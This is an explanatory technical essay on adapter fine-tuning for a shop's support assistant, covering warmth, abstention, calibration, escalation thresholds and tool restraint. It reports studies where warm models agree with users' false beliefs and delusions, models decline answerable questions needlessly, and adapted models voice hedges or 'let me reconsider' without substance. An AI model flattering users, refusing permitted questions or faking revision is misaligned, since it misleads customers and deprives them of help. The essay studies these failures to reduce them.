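The gap in error rate between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the message expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion.

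Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, except that the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter on average, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

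To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

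They also tried asking for warmth without training, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). Accuracy often still fell, but usually by less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently. The largest drops, when the user stated a wrong belief, were 14 points for Qwen-2.5-32B and 12 for Llama-3.1-70B. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by moving the tone from the adapter to the prompt.

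All of these tests were closed-book, so the study shows that a warm model is worse at answering from its weights, but not whether it would contradict a returns policy in its context.

### Whether warmth was the cause

The cold models are a useful control but not a neutral one, because training a model to be terse might improve its accuracy and hide some damage from the training itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a neutral control by training models on ShareGPT replies with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the original study. They also made a warm version, using the original study's rewriting prompt, and an adaptive version, in which the tone depended on the subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of their eleven tests.

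| Model and test | Before training | Unchanged tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
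| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |

Training with no change of tone lowered the score in all nine rows. The warm version did worse than the version with unchanged tone in four rows, better in four, and the same in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that long, casual conversations are a poor match for tests of single factual questions.

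That objection is serious and may well be right for small models. Llama-3.1-8B was also the only model in the Nature study that lost general ability, and the cold control covered only larger models. The objection is weaker for those larger models, because their cold versions were trained on the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. If the conversations were the problem, the cold versions should have lost accuracy too. The newer study's training also seems to have done more damage overall. With no change of tone, it cut the score on school mathematics from 39% to 25% for Llama and from 82% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas the warm models in the Nature study did about as well as before on the same test.

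Prompting gives another reason to think that warmth itself can reduce accuracy, because a prompt doesn't change any weights. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Prompting for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the best TriviaQA score of any prompt they tried. But the effect varied by model and task. The instruction to be warm everywhere raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason, and halved its score on medical reasoning.

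The newer study provides little evidence on whether warm models agree more with false beliefs. Before any training, the three models resisted the user's view in only 4% to 6% of cases on its sycophancy test, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

An informal replication on the forum LessWrong, *emergent sycophancy*, also had a control with an unchanged tone. It trained versions of a model on answers to 2,500 ShareGPT questions, then tested each in scripted conversations with a user who became increasingly deluded. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the control did, and the cold version less. Adding a compliment to the start of otherwise unchanged answers seemed to make the model slightly worse, while adding emojis made no clear difference. The evidence is weak because there were only nine scripts, but it suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general,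 made the model go along with delusions more.

The same author had trouble reproducing the original result on false beliefs. When the user asserted a wrong answer, about as many of the model's answers improved as got worse. The author also doubted some of the grading on TruthfulQA. One question is what happens if you open an umbrella indoors. The reference answer is that you might knock something over, so a grader could fail a model for mentioning that people consider it bad luck. The author did not have the original code or data and says the replication may be at fault.

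Warmth probably reduces accuracy in some models, particularly when a user is sad or mistaken. The 7.4-point average is less certain as an estimate of the effect of warmth alone, because no study has compared warm, cold and unchanged replies on the larger models with the same training settings.

### Whether the training answers rewarded agreement

The training data may have encouraged agreement without containing any false statements. The preprint of the Nature study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the prompt for GPT-4o's rewrites of the replies. GPT-4o had to preserve all factual details and change only the style, but it also had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, offer reassurance and encouragement, and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings.

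The models seem to have learnt to validate the user's feelings everywhere. One sample answer in the preprint opens with "I totally get where you're coming from!" even though the diagnostic question expresses no feelings. Validating someone's feelings is different from endorsing their beliefs, but a model can only learn the difference if some of its training answers do one without the other. A set of friendly replies to ordinary requests may contain few that kindly correct a user who is wrong.

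This would explain why sadness and false beliefs made the warm models worse. It doesn't explain the extra errors on plain trivia questions, where the user has stated no belief to agree with. Some of those errors may come from the general damage that Shi and colleagues describe.

The link between warmth and agreement may also predate the adapter. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth in conversation to be kind, and that models may absorb this pattern from their training text. Preference training could strengthen it, because answers that match a user's stated view often earn higher ratings, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models*. If so, an adapter that only moves the model towards a warmer way of speaking could also make it agree more, without storing anything about agreement.

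*Emergent sycophancy* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which the model's own warm opening influences the rest of its answer. The compliment experiment fits this. Telling the model in a prompt to begin with a compliment had a much stronger effect than training it on the original answers with compliments added at the start, which taught it to flatter the user and then answer as before. No experiment has separated this mechanism from an older link between warmth and agreement, but under either one, what follows the warm opening in the training answers should matter a great deal.

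Several results suggest that better examples help. Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warm models gave in to harmful requests less often when their training data paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled their tests, with a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and a warm one for emotional support. They compared it with a version that used the same prompts but was warm throughout. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, the adaptive version scored 42% to the warm version's 27% on Llama, 51% to 22% on Qwen3, and 62% to 55% on DeepSeek-R1. Because of the resemblance between training examples and tests, the scores may overstate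 how well either version would do elsewhere, but both had that advantage.

For the furniture shop, the example answers therefore need to include replies to customers who are both upset and wrong. A customer might write that she is miserable about her cracked desk and thinks she has 60 days to return it. A reply that only sympathises teaches the adapter to be kind but doesn't correct her mistake. A better example would include the returns policy in the prompt, and its reply would apologise for the desk and then tell her plainly that she has 30 days.

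## Uncertainty and abstention

Training a model to admit ignorance is harder than training it to adopt a tone, because the right behaviour depends on what the model knows. The furniture shop's assistant can apologise to every customer whose desk arrives cracked, but it should admit ignorance only when it lacks the answer. If someone asks how long EU law gives online buyers to withdraw from a purchase, it should say 14 days, which the base model probably knows. If someone asks for the shop's own return period and the policy isn't in the input, it should say it doesn't know. The wording of these similar questions doesn't show which reply is right.

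Adapters can learn to tell such cases apart when the training labels come from the model's own right and wrong answers, at least in models of several billion parameters. If the examples only show uncertain wording, an adapter can learn the phrases without learning when to use them.

### Labels from the model's own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) pointed out that whether a model knows an answer depends on the particular model. A developer therefore has to test the model to find out. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-chat this way in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, using questions from TriviaQA.

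1. They sampled ten answers from the model to each question.
2. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.
3. If all ten answers were right, they labelled the question as known and used one of the model's own correct answers as the training target.
4. Otherwise they labelled it as unknown, and the target was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.
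5. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and tested it on new questions, including some from other datasets.

Training a model to say "I don't know" when it can't answer fits the rule of keeping behaviour in the adapter and facts in retrieval, because no training target contains a fact the model couldn't already state. After training, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 79% of the test questions. But the supervised version also declined many questions it could have answered. Preference training with DPO reduced these unnecessary refusals. The training pairs ranked the correct answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above the model's own wrong answer for unknown ones.

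Some of the excess caution probably came from requiring ten right answers out of ten. If the samples are independent, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of counting as known. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead labels a question as unknown only if all five sampled answers are wrong, so a question that the model gets right just 30% of the time has a 17% chance of that label. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary "I don't know". A developer can also avoid a threshold by teaching the model a probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a question with 20 right samples and 10 wrong ones went into the training set 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown.

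The grader affects the labels too. When *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested Llama 3.2-3B on science questions, exact matching found no right answer among the five samples for 40% of the questions. With a judge model that accepted rewordings, the figure was 14%. The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 93% of answers, while exact matching agreed on 63% to 71%. A developer who used exact matching would have taught the model to decline about a quarter of the questions needlessly.

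That paper's method has one drawback for anyone who wants to keep facts out of the weights. For an unknown question, the training target is the correct answer followed by a special marker that means "I don't know". This worked better than replacing the whole answer with the marker, but the model then trains on facts it didn't have. The method does give these examples less weight. With S samples and a share k of them right, the weight is

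w = (S·k + 1)/(S + 1)

so with five samples an unknown question counts one-sixth as much as one the model always gets right. Even so, an adapter could store a fact that comes up often in the examples.

Sampling closed-book answers shows what the model knows from its weights. For questions about the shop's own policies, the label should instead depend on whether the retrieved passages contain the answer.

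### Labels from another model

Each model knows different things, so a developer can't safely reuse these labels for another model and has to test each model again. *KARL* (2026) makes this point about supervised abstention training in general.

Suppose a large model can answer 70 out of 100 questions, and a small model can answer 40 of those 70. If a developer trains the small model on labels that mark which questions the large model can answer, 30 questions that the small model can't answer are labelled "answer", which teaches it to guess. Training the large model on the small model's labels teaches it to decline 30 questions that it could have answered. Developers can easily make the first mistake because they often use a large model to write training examples for a small one. The large model hedges only where it is unsure, so the examples give confident answers to some questions that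 the small model can't answer.

Some copied labels will be right, because obscure questions are hard for most models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measured how often different models agree with statements and found that the raw rates correlate strongly across models, while each model's deviations from the average barely do. A model can therefore predict much of its own behaviour just by describing a typical model. To train models to predict the rest, the paper fits LoRA adapters to the narrower question of how many more or fewer times than a typical model they would say yes. The paper studies agreement rather than knowledge, but by the same reasoning, copied labels would probably teach a model which questions are generally hard, but not where it differs from other models.

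### Calibration and useful hedging

A model can also say how sure it is. It is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort N answers into groups by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

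where n_b is the number of answers in group b, and the other two terms are that group's share of right answers and its average confidence. Zero is perfect.

A model that is right 58% of the time and attaches "58% sure" to every answer has a perfect ECE of zero, but a customer can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5.

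A support assistant seldom gives percentages, so a developer needs a measure that works for ordinary hedging. Sadasivan (2026) provides one in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*. Sadasivan asked Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model with about 2.3 billion effective parameters, 100 questions on French cooking. One check counted an answer as right if it covered at least half of a list of required facts, and another classified it as assertive or hedged. The measure is the share of wrong answers that the model hedges minus the share of right answers that it hedges. The table compares the measured result with those of two invented assistants that have the same 58 right answers.

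| Assistant | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B (measured) | 5 of 58 (9%) | 4 of 42 (10%) | 1 point |
| Hedges everywhere (invented) | 58 of 58 (100%) | 42 of 42 (100%) | 0 points |
| Hedges appropriately (invented) | 6 of 58 (10%) | 34 of 42 (81%) | 71 points |

An assistant that hedges every answer scores zero because its hedges don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma scores only slightly higher because it asserts about 91% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. A test that counted only hedges, or only hedged wrong answers, would give the highest rating to the assistant that always hedges.

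The same calculation changes how some published results look. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares its method with *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method that trains a model to add an expression of uncertainty to answers it doesn't know. On medical questions, R-Tuning marked 75% of its right answers as uncertain. Of all the answers it marked, 83% were wrong, only slightly more than the roughly 80% of all its answers that were wrong. The published rates imply that it marked about 90% of its wrong answers, a gap of only 14 points between wrong and right answers. The newer method marked 22% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a gap of 29 points. On science questions, R-Tuning had the larger gap, marking 44% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. The newer method marked 4% and 22%, so it gave few needless warnings but missed most of the errors.

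*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes two standard failures of abstention training: the model declines too often, or it keeps inventing answers. A developer can trade one for the other by moving the threshold for declining, so the way to tell whether the model has become better at recognising which questions to decline is to compare how often it declines those with how often it declines questions it should answer.

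### An adapter that grades answers

The best evidence that an adapter can learn to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones comes from Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They used six models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They graded each model's answers to questions from 16 datasets, then trained a rank-8 adapter on about 20,000 graded answers. Given a question and a proposed answer, the adapted model predicted whether the answer was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" served as its confidence.

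The adapters gave better confidence estimates than prompting the same models did, and 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000. Penalizing the adapter for drifting from the base model's predictions lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%.

The skill also transferred to new subjects and question formats. The training data had almost no questions on social science, but the adapters did about as well there as on other subjects. Adapters trained on multiple-choice questions still worked on open-ended ones, though transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice questions worked better. The adapters were also better than prompting at giving lower confidence to answers to unanswerable questions.

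Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the adapters had only learnt which topics are hard. They kept the grades but replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the question could predict the grade. Adapters trained this way did surprisingly well, but clearly worse than those trained on the real answers. So the adapters had learnt something about both the topics and whether an answer fits its question.

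Neither part seems to require much self-knowledge. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B did. A developer with a small set of graded answers could therefore have a stronger model do the predicting. The grades still have to describe the model whose errors the developer wants to predict, so copied labels remain unsuitable.

The unadapted model wrote the answers and the adapted one graded them. This is the study's main limitation for a support assistant, because it doesn't show that a single adapter can both answer in a house tone and hedge in the right places.

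Newer work suggests why a small adapter might be enough. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal states contain well-calibrated information about whether its answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when the models answer both. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) concludes that calibration training mainly improves the link between an existing signal and the stated confidence. If so, an adapter should need little capacity, because it has to learn that link rather than a list of facts.

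Rewards can also train stated confidence, but as described earlier, RL can only reinforce what the model samples. Models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale, so they may rarely produce a low value that can be rewarded. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first uses supervised fine-tuning to spread out the model's confidence values. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that calibration learnt on mathematics problems carried over to graduate-level science questions and to TriviaQA in models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, without the confidence settling at an uninformative average. It treats SimpleQA, a harder test of obscure facts, as a separate and more extreme case.

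### Questions that nobody could answer

Sampling a model's answers and comparing them with a reference answer can find gaps in its knowledge, but it can't find questions that have no right answer as asked. If a customer writes "How long do I have to return it?" without saying what she bought, the model has to ask her, however much it knows.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They sorted the questions into six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the information may be out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. In their example of a missing detail, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. They counted any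 reply that avoided a definitive answer as an abstention, including a request for clarification, and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, so they also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, which was generally high.

Most models did well on questions with no known answer and poorly on the other kinds. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, and the reasoning models often made up details missing from the question. In one open model tested after each stage of its training beyond pretraining, abstention improved overall but not for questions that lacked context. The final stage, RL that rewards checkable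 right answers, made abstention worse, as one would expect when a justified "I can't tell" earns no reward.

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't describe current models, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The variation between situations is the more durable result. It suggests that admitting ignorance involves several separate habits, and that an adapter trained on trivia labels might not learn to question a false premise. A carefully written system prompt also improved abstention, so a developer should try one before training anything and use it as the baseline for the adapter.

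### A stance that survives the loss of facts

If a disposition is separate from facts, it should persist when the facts are gone. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tested this in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* by removing a model's knowledge of an event and checking whether it still responded to the event in the same way.

The researchers studied two pairs of opposed communities: Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and conservative and liberal Americans on Twitter. Experts read the communities' real posts about three events, drew up categories for how the posts dealt with the evidence, and labelled a sample by hand. GPT-4 agreed well with the experts on that sample, so it labelled the full set. Russian bloggers writing about the massacre in Bucha, for example, often called it staged or cited the lack of official proof. To give models each community's outlook,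 the researchers gave some only an instruction, such as to write as a Russian military blogger. They fine-tuned others on the community's posts from before the event, using QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a base model stored at reduced numerical precision. Full fine-tuning had given equivalent results in early trials.

To remove the event, the team found the attention components whose outputs most resembled the model's internal representation of it and scaled those outputs down to almost nothing. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%. When the question described the event in other words, the model named the place in 3.2% of cases, down from 87.6%. Prompts designed to coax the name out succeeded 4.8% of the time, down from 91.8%. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 98%.

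The models then responded to snippets about the event with its name removed. The researchers compared the mix of stances in these responses with the mix in the community's real posts, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. For Russian bloggers and Bucha, the fine-tuned model's distance was 0.11 after the deletion, compared with 0.08 for a version that kept its knowledge, 0.29 for a model tuned to the opposite community, and 0.46 for a model with no community training. The other events and communities gave similar results. The fine-tuned models also usually took the same stance when they responded five times to the same prompt.

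This is good evidence that an adapter can carry a way of responding that doesn't rely on remembering the event, but weaker evidence that the model learned it from the adapter. The instruction alone scored 0.15 on the same test and, for liberal Americans, did slightly better than fine-tuning, so the base model evidently had these outlooks already. The prompts also contained clues. For example, a snippet about Western media reporting alleged Russian crimes in a Ukrainian town identifies the accused, which may be enough for a model to predict what a Russian blogger would say. The researchers also concede that they can't guarantee the deletion was complete.

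The stance that survived was badly calibrated. The Russian-tuned model had lost all knowledge of Bucha, yet it called the reports "a carefully orchestrated information provocation", where a well-calibrated model would have said that it couldn't judge them. In another example, a model that had lost the event was asked what happened in Bucha in 2022, and it described a town in Lower Austria with an 8th-century castle. The experiment separates a disposition from facts, but it also shows that a model can behave consistently under uncertainty and still be confidently wrong.

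### Small models that learnt the phrases

Sadasivan tried and failed to train small models to check their own work, acknowledge uncertainty and accept correction, which are dispositions a shop would want. Several larger open models wrote the 1,085 training examples in stages. One added warmth, another rigour and a third self-criticism, and a last pass added a consistent format and honest statements of uncertainty. Sadasivan trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B, and used two other models only in experiments without adapters.

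Sadasivan rechecked two large apparent gains from the training before publishing and found that both came from measurement errors. A draft paper had reported that Qwen3-0.6B gained 15.3 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 33.9 points on a score for awareness of its own uncertainty.

The programming test had cut off every answer after 512 tokens. Under that limit the base model solved 14.6% of the problems and the adapted model 29.9%. With 1,024 tokens, the base model solved 36.0% and the adapted model 28.0%, so the gain became a loss of 8.0 points. The short limit had hidden more than half of the base model's correct solutions. (Sadasivan's own explanation is hard to follow. It says that the base model's answers suffered less from the cut-off, which would have made the adapted model look worse.)

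A judge model assigned the awareness score based on 500 answers, but its instructions for the adapted model differed from those for the base model. When scoring the adapted model, it counted hedging phrases from the training data as good calibration, whether or not they were in the right places. With identical instructions, the adapted model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the base model 12.39.

In other tests, the adapted models also seemed to learn form without substance. When a user said the first answer was wrong, the base model recovered in 10.5% of cases and the adapted model in 7.5%. The adapted model had learnt to write phrases such as "let me reconsider" but not to revise the answer. Training Gemma on French cooking reduced the average share of required facts in an answer from 0.452 to 0.379, even though the training answers contained the right facts. Qwen3-1.7B lost 15.8 points on a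 coding test with an adapter on the attention layers and 20.7 points with one on all layers. The training data was an obvious cause of these losses, because 89% of the example answers were essays and the test required code.

These results are evidence against the idea that an adapter picks up a disposition by imitating text that displays it, but they are too weak to show that small models can't learn one. The paper has a single author and covers no model above 2.3 billion parameters, and some of the differences, such as 0.32 points out of 25, are too small to mean much. The data was also unusually uniform in style, with the same warm openings and headings throughout, while the content varied between answers. Sadasivan suggests that training therefore favoured style over content.

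Another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is the labels. The hedges in the training answers came from much larger models, so they marked what those models were unsure of. The student, with 0.6 billion parameters, could not learn the limits of its own knowledge from them. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* used a 3-billion-parameter model, not much larger than Gemma 4 E2B, with labels from the model's own answers. That model marked wrong answers far more often than right ones. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the labels seem at least as likely a cause as model size.

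Size may still matter, because the smallest models may lack the internal signal of correctness that researchers report in larger ones. An adapter would then have no signal on which to base its hedges. Sadasivan also looked for such a signal in Gemma, using a classifier on the model's final internal state. Its AUROC was 0.68 in cross-validation on the original 100 questions but only 0.52, barely above guessing, on 193 new ones. Because the classifier was linear and read only the end of each answer, it could have missed a signal elsewhere.

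### Examples without any "I don't know"

Training can also remove a base model's tendency to hedge or decline when it lacks the facts. In *LoRA on Your Own Q&A*, a single informal report from ai-field-notes, a practitioner trained a rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 231 questions and answers about their own technical articles. The base model, which had never seen the articles, hedged or declined on 61% of 44 test questions. With the adapter, it hedged on none.

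The adapted model did get more right. A judge model rated eight of its answers as correct, up from four. But the number with a wrong key fact went from 20 to 22, and now none of them carried a warning. Asked for the port number of a database, the model said 8000, which appears in the articles for a different service, instead of 5432. (The judge still scored three of its answers as refusals or as having no content, so the two ways of counting don't quite agree.)

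The practitioner had filtered refusals out of the training data, so every example taught the model to give a short, confident answer. A furniture shop could do the same without noticing. Its human agents can look up an order or ask a colleague before they reply, so they will rarely say they don't know. Chats like these would give an adapter almost no examples of when to say so. The shop would have to add such examples, choosing the questions by testing its own model.

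## Escalation and tool restraint

Whether an assistant should escalate a case to a person, or refrain from using a tool, depends on the consequences as well as on the model's confidence. If it has 88% confidence in an answer, it should reply when a mistake would do little harm and escalate when a mistake would do serious harm. An adapter may learn to make such decisions, but the consequences are facts specific to each shop, and they change. Training can clearly reduce unwanted tool calls, though the main studies of this don't mention adapters. One study found that adapters did badly at whole procedures, but their low rank is only one of several possible explanations.

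### When to hand over

Suppose a wrong answer costs the furniture shop €50 in refunds and lost custom, and passing a case to the returns team costs €5 of staff time. If the assistant's chance of error is e, answering costs 50e on average. Handing over is cheaper when

50e > 5, or e > 10%.

When the chance of error is 20%, answering costs €10 on average, so a €5 handover saves €5. When the chance is 4%, answering costs €2 on average, so the same handover wastes €3.

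*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives the general rule. If escalating costs c_ℓ in labour and a wrong action costs c_w, the assistant should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − c_ℓ/c_w

which is 90% for the shop. The paper proves that no other threshold minimises the expected cost.

This rule assumes that the person always gets the case right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption. In its version, an agent that is about to answer should escalate when its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the helper's reliability, γ is the cost of escalating and L is the loss from an error. If the returns team is right 95% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 90% to 85%. The threshold is higher when the agent still has many costly steps ahead, because a handover also avoids those steps.

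The previous section described how to estimate the chance of error by sampling or with a trained grader. The costs take more guesswork. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. It estimates the cost of an error from the business a company would lose if customers left, which is much harder to measure.

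A developer who can't estimate these costs can set an accuracy target instead. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for an automated judge that passes doubtful cases to a stronger model. It tries several thresholds on a small labelled sample of the real workload and picks the cheapest one that keeps accuracy close to the stronger model's. With only about 100 labels, the measured difference in accuracy is uncertain by several points.

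### When a tool call is worth its cost

The same arithmetic applies to tools. Suppose an order lookup costs €2 in fees and waiting time. If it raises the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 93%, it prevents eight errors per hundred questions, which is worth 0.08 × €50 = €4 per question, so the assistant should make the call. If accuracy would rise only from 91% to 93%, the call is worth €1, and the assistant should answer without it. At these prices, a call has to raise accuracy by more than 4 percentage points to be worth making.

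This comparison leaves out handing over to the returns team. At 85% accuracy, answering immediately costs €7.50 on average, calling and then answering costs €5.50, and handing over costs €5. But the assistant can also make the call before deciding whether to hand over. Suppose the lookup finds the order nine times in ten, and the assistant is 99% accurate when it does and 39% accurate when it doesn't, or 93% overall. If the assistant answers when the lookup finds the order and hands over otherwise, the average cost falls to €2.95: €2 for the call, €0.45 for errors and €0.50 for handovers. The training examples should therefore include handovers that follow a tool result.

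*From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training shapes the search for information, separates recognising uncertainty from estimating whether retrieval is worthwhile. An assistant may be very unsure of an answer and still have no reason to search if searching wouldn't help.

### Keeping the threshold adjustable

Training examples imply a threshold for handing over, even if nobody writes it down. If the shop labels its examples assuming that a handover costs €5 and a wrong answer costs €50, the adapter learns to hand over when the chance of error reaches about 10%. In December, when the returns team has a long queue, a handover might cost €15, and the threshold should rise to 30%. The adapter would still hand over a case with a 20% chance of error, which costs €15, although answering would have an expected cost of only €10.

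A developer can find a model's existing escalation threshold. *Act or Escalate?* compares questions on which the model has different levels of accuracy and finds the accuracy level at which it escalates half the time.

The safest way to keep the threshold adjustable is to store it outside the model's weights. The model produces a confidence score, and ordinary software compares it with the current threshold, as in *LLM Performance Predictors*. The shop can then change the threshold without retraining.

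Another way is to state the costs in the prompt and vary them during training. A question with a 20% chance of error would appear twice, once with a handover cost of €5 and a handover as the target, and once with a handover cost of €15 and an answer as the target. Only the costs differ, so the adapter has to use them to get both examples right. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Huang and colleagues describe RL methods that train one search policy to work under different search budgets, but a limit on searches is probably easier to follow than a ratio of two costs.

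### What the training examples need

If the refund tool appears only in training chats where the assistant uses it, the adapter may learn to use the tool whenever it is available. The shop needs examples in which the tool is present and the right response is something else:

- The returns policy in the prompt already answers the question, so the assistant answers without looking up the order.
- The customer wants a refund but hasn't identified the order, so the assistant asks which one she means.
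- The customer wants a €350 refund, and the policy in the prompt requires a person to approve anything above €200. The assistant hands over, even though it has everything the refund tool needs.

Each of these examples should have a close counterpart in which calling the tool is right, such as the same request for €150. Otherwise the adapter might learn a shortcut, such as never calling the refund tool when the customer is angry.

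Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a test and a training set along these lines. They started with existing questions that had a correct tool call, and used a model to keep only those that needed a tool. From each question they made up to three versions. One kept the original question and its call. Another asked for something related that the tool couldn't provide, so the right response was to admit this. A third left out a detail that the tool required, so the right response was to ask for it. The training set has 2,000 questions of each kind.

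Every question in *When2Call* needs a tool, so it has no cases where a call is possible but unnecessary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, cover these cases with When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments. It pairs tasks that need a tool with easier ones that don't. Neither benchmark covers permission. An assistant may also discover partway through a task that it should stop, for instance when a lookup shows that the order is worth more than €200. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares its benchmark with 13 others and finds that none combines a tool environment, paired tasks and cases where the agent should stop midway.

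### Too many calls and too few

Ross and colleagues compared two ways of using their data on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One added the examples to supervised fine-tuning. The other began with ordinary supervised training on tool use, then applied preference training. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its last two columns come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

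| Training | *When2Call* score (F1) | Invents a tool when it has none | Makes the right call when one is needed | Makes no call when the tools are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use examples | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Supervised, with *When2Call* examples | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary examples, then preference training | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

With supervised training, the model made fewer unnecessary calls but lost nearly 5 points on the calls it should have made. Preference training produced more restraint without a similar loss, although the smaller model still lost about 4 points. Differences in the data may explain part of the advantage. The preference data had a higher share of questions where a call was right and included pairs contrasting a correct call with a damaged one.

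Cruder examples of restraint didn't work well either. When Ross and colleagues paired tools at random with unrelated questions, the smaller model improved on *When2Call* but called tools too rarely. For supervised training, they got the best overall results with two examples of tool use for every example of asking or declining. That ratio is a starting point for developers, because the best ratio depends on the model and the rest of the data.

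Ross and colleagues don't mention LoRA. They trained on 64 high-end GPUs with very low learning rates, which suggests they updated all the weights.

Prompting gives only limited control over tool calls. When Sun, Liu and colleagues prompted models to make fewer calls, the models skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool still lowered accuracy too much on hard tasks. The team got much better results with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state to judge whether it needs the tool. The probe reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, while the best alternative with similar accuracy reduced calls by 4.2%. The models' internal states apparently contained a usable signal that prompting didn't bring out. An adapter might learn to act on that signal, and a developer can check by counting necessary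 and unnecessary calls before and after training.

### Rewards that include the cost of a call

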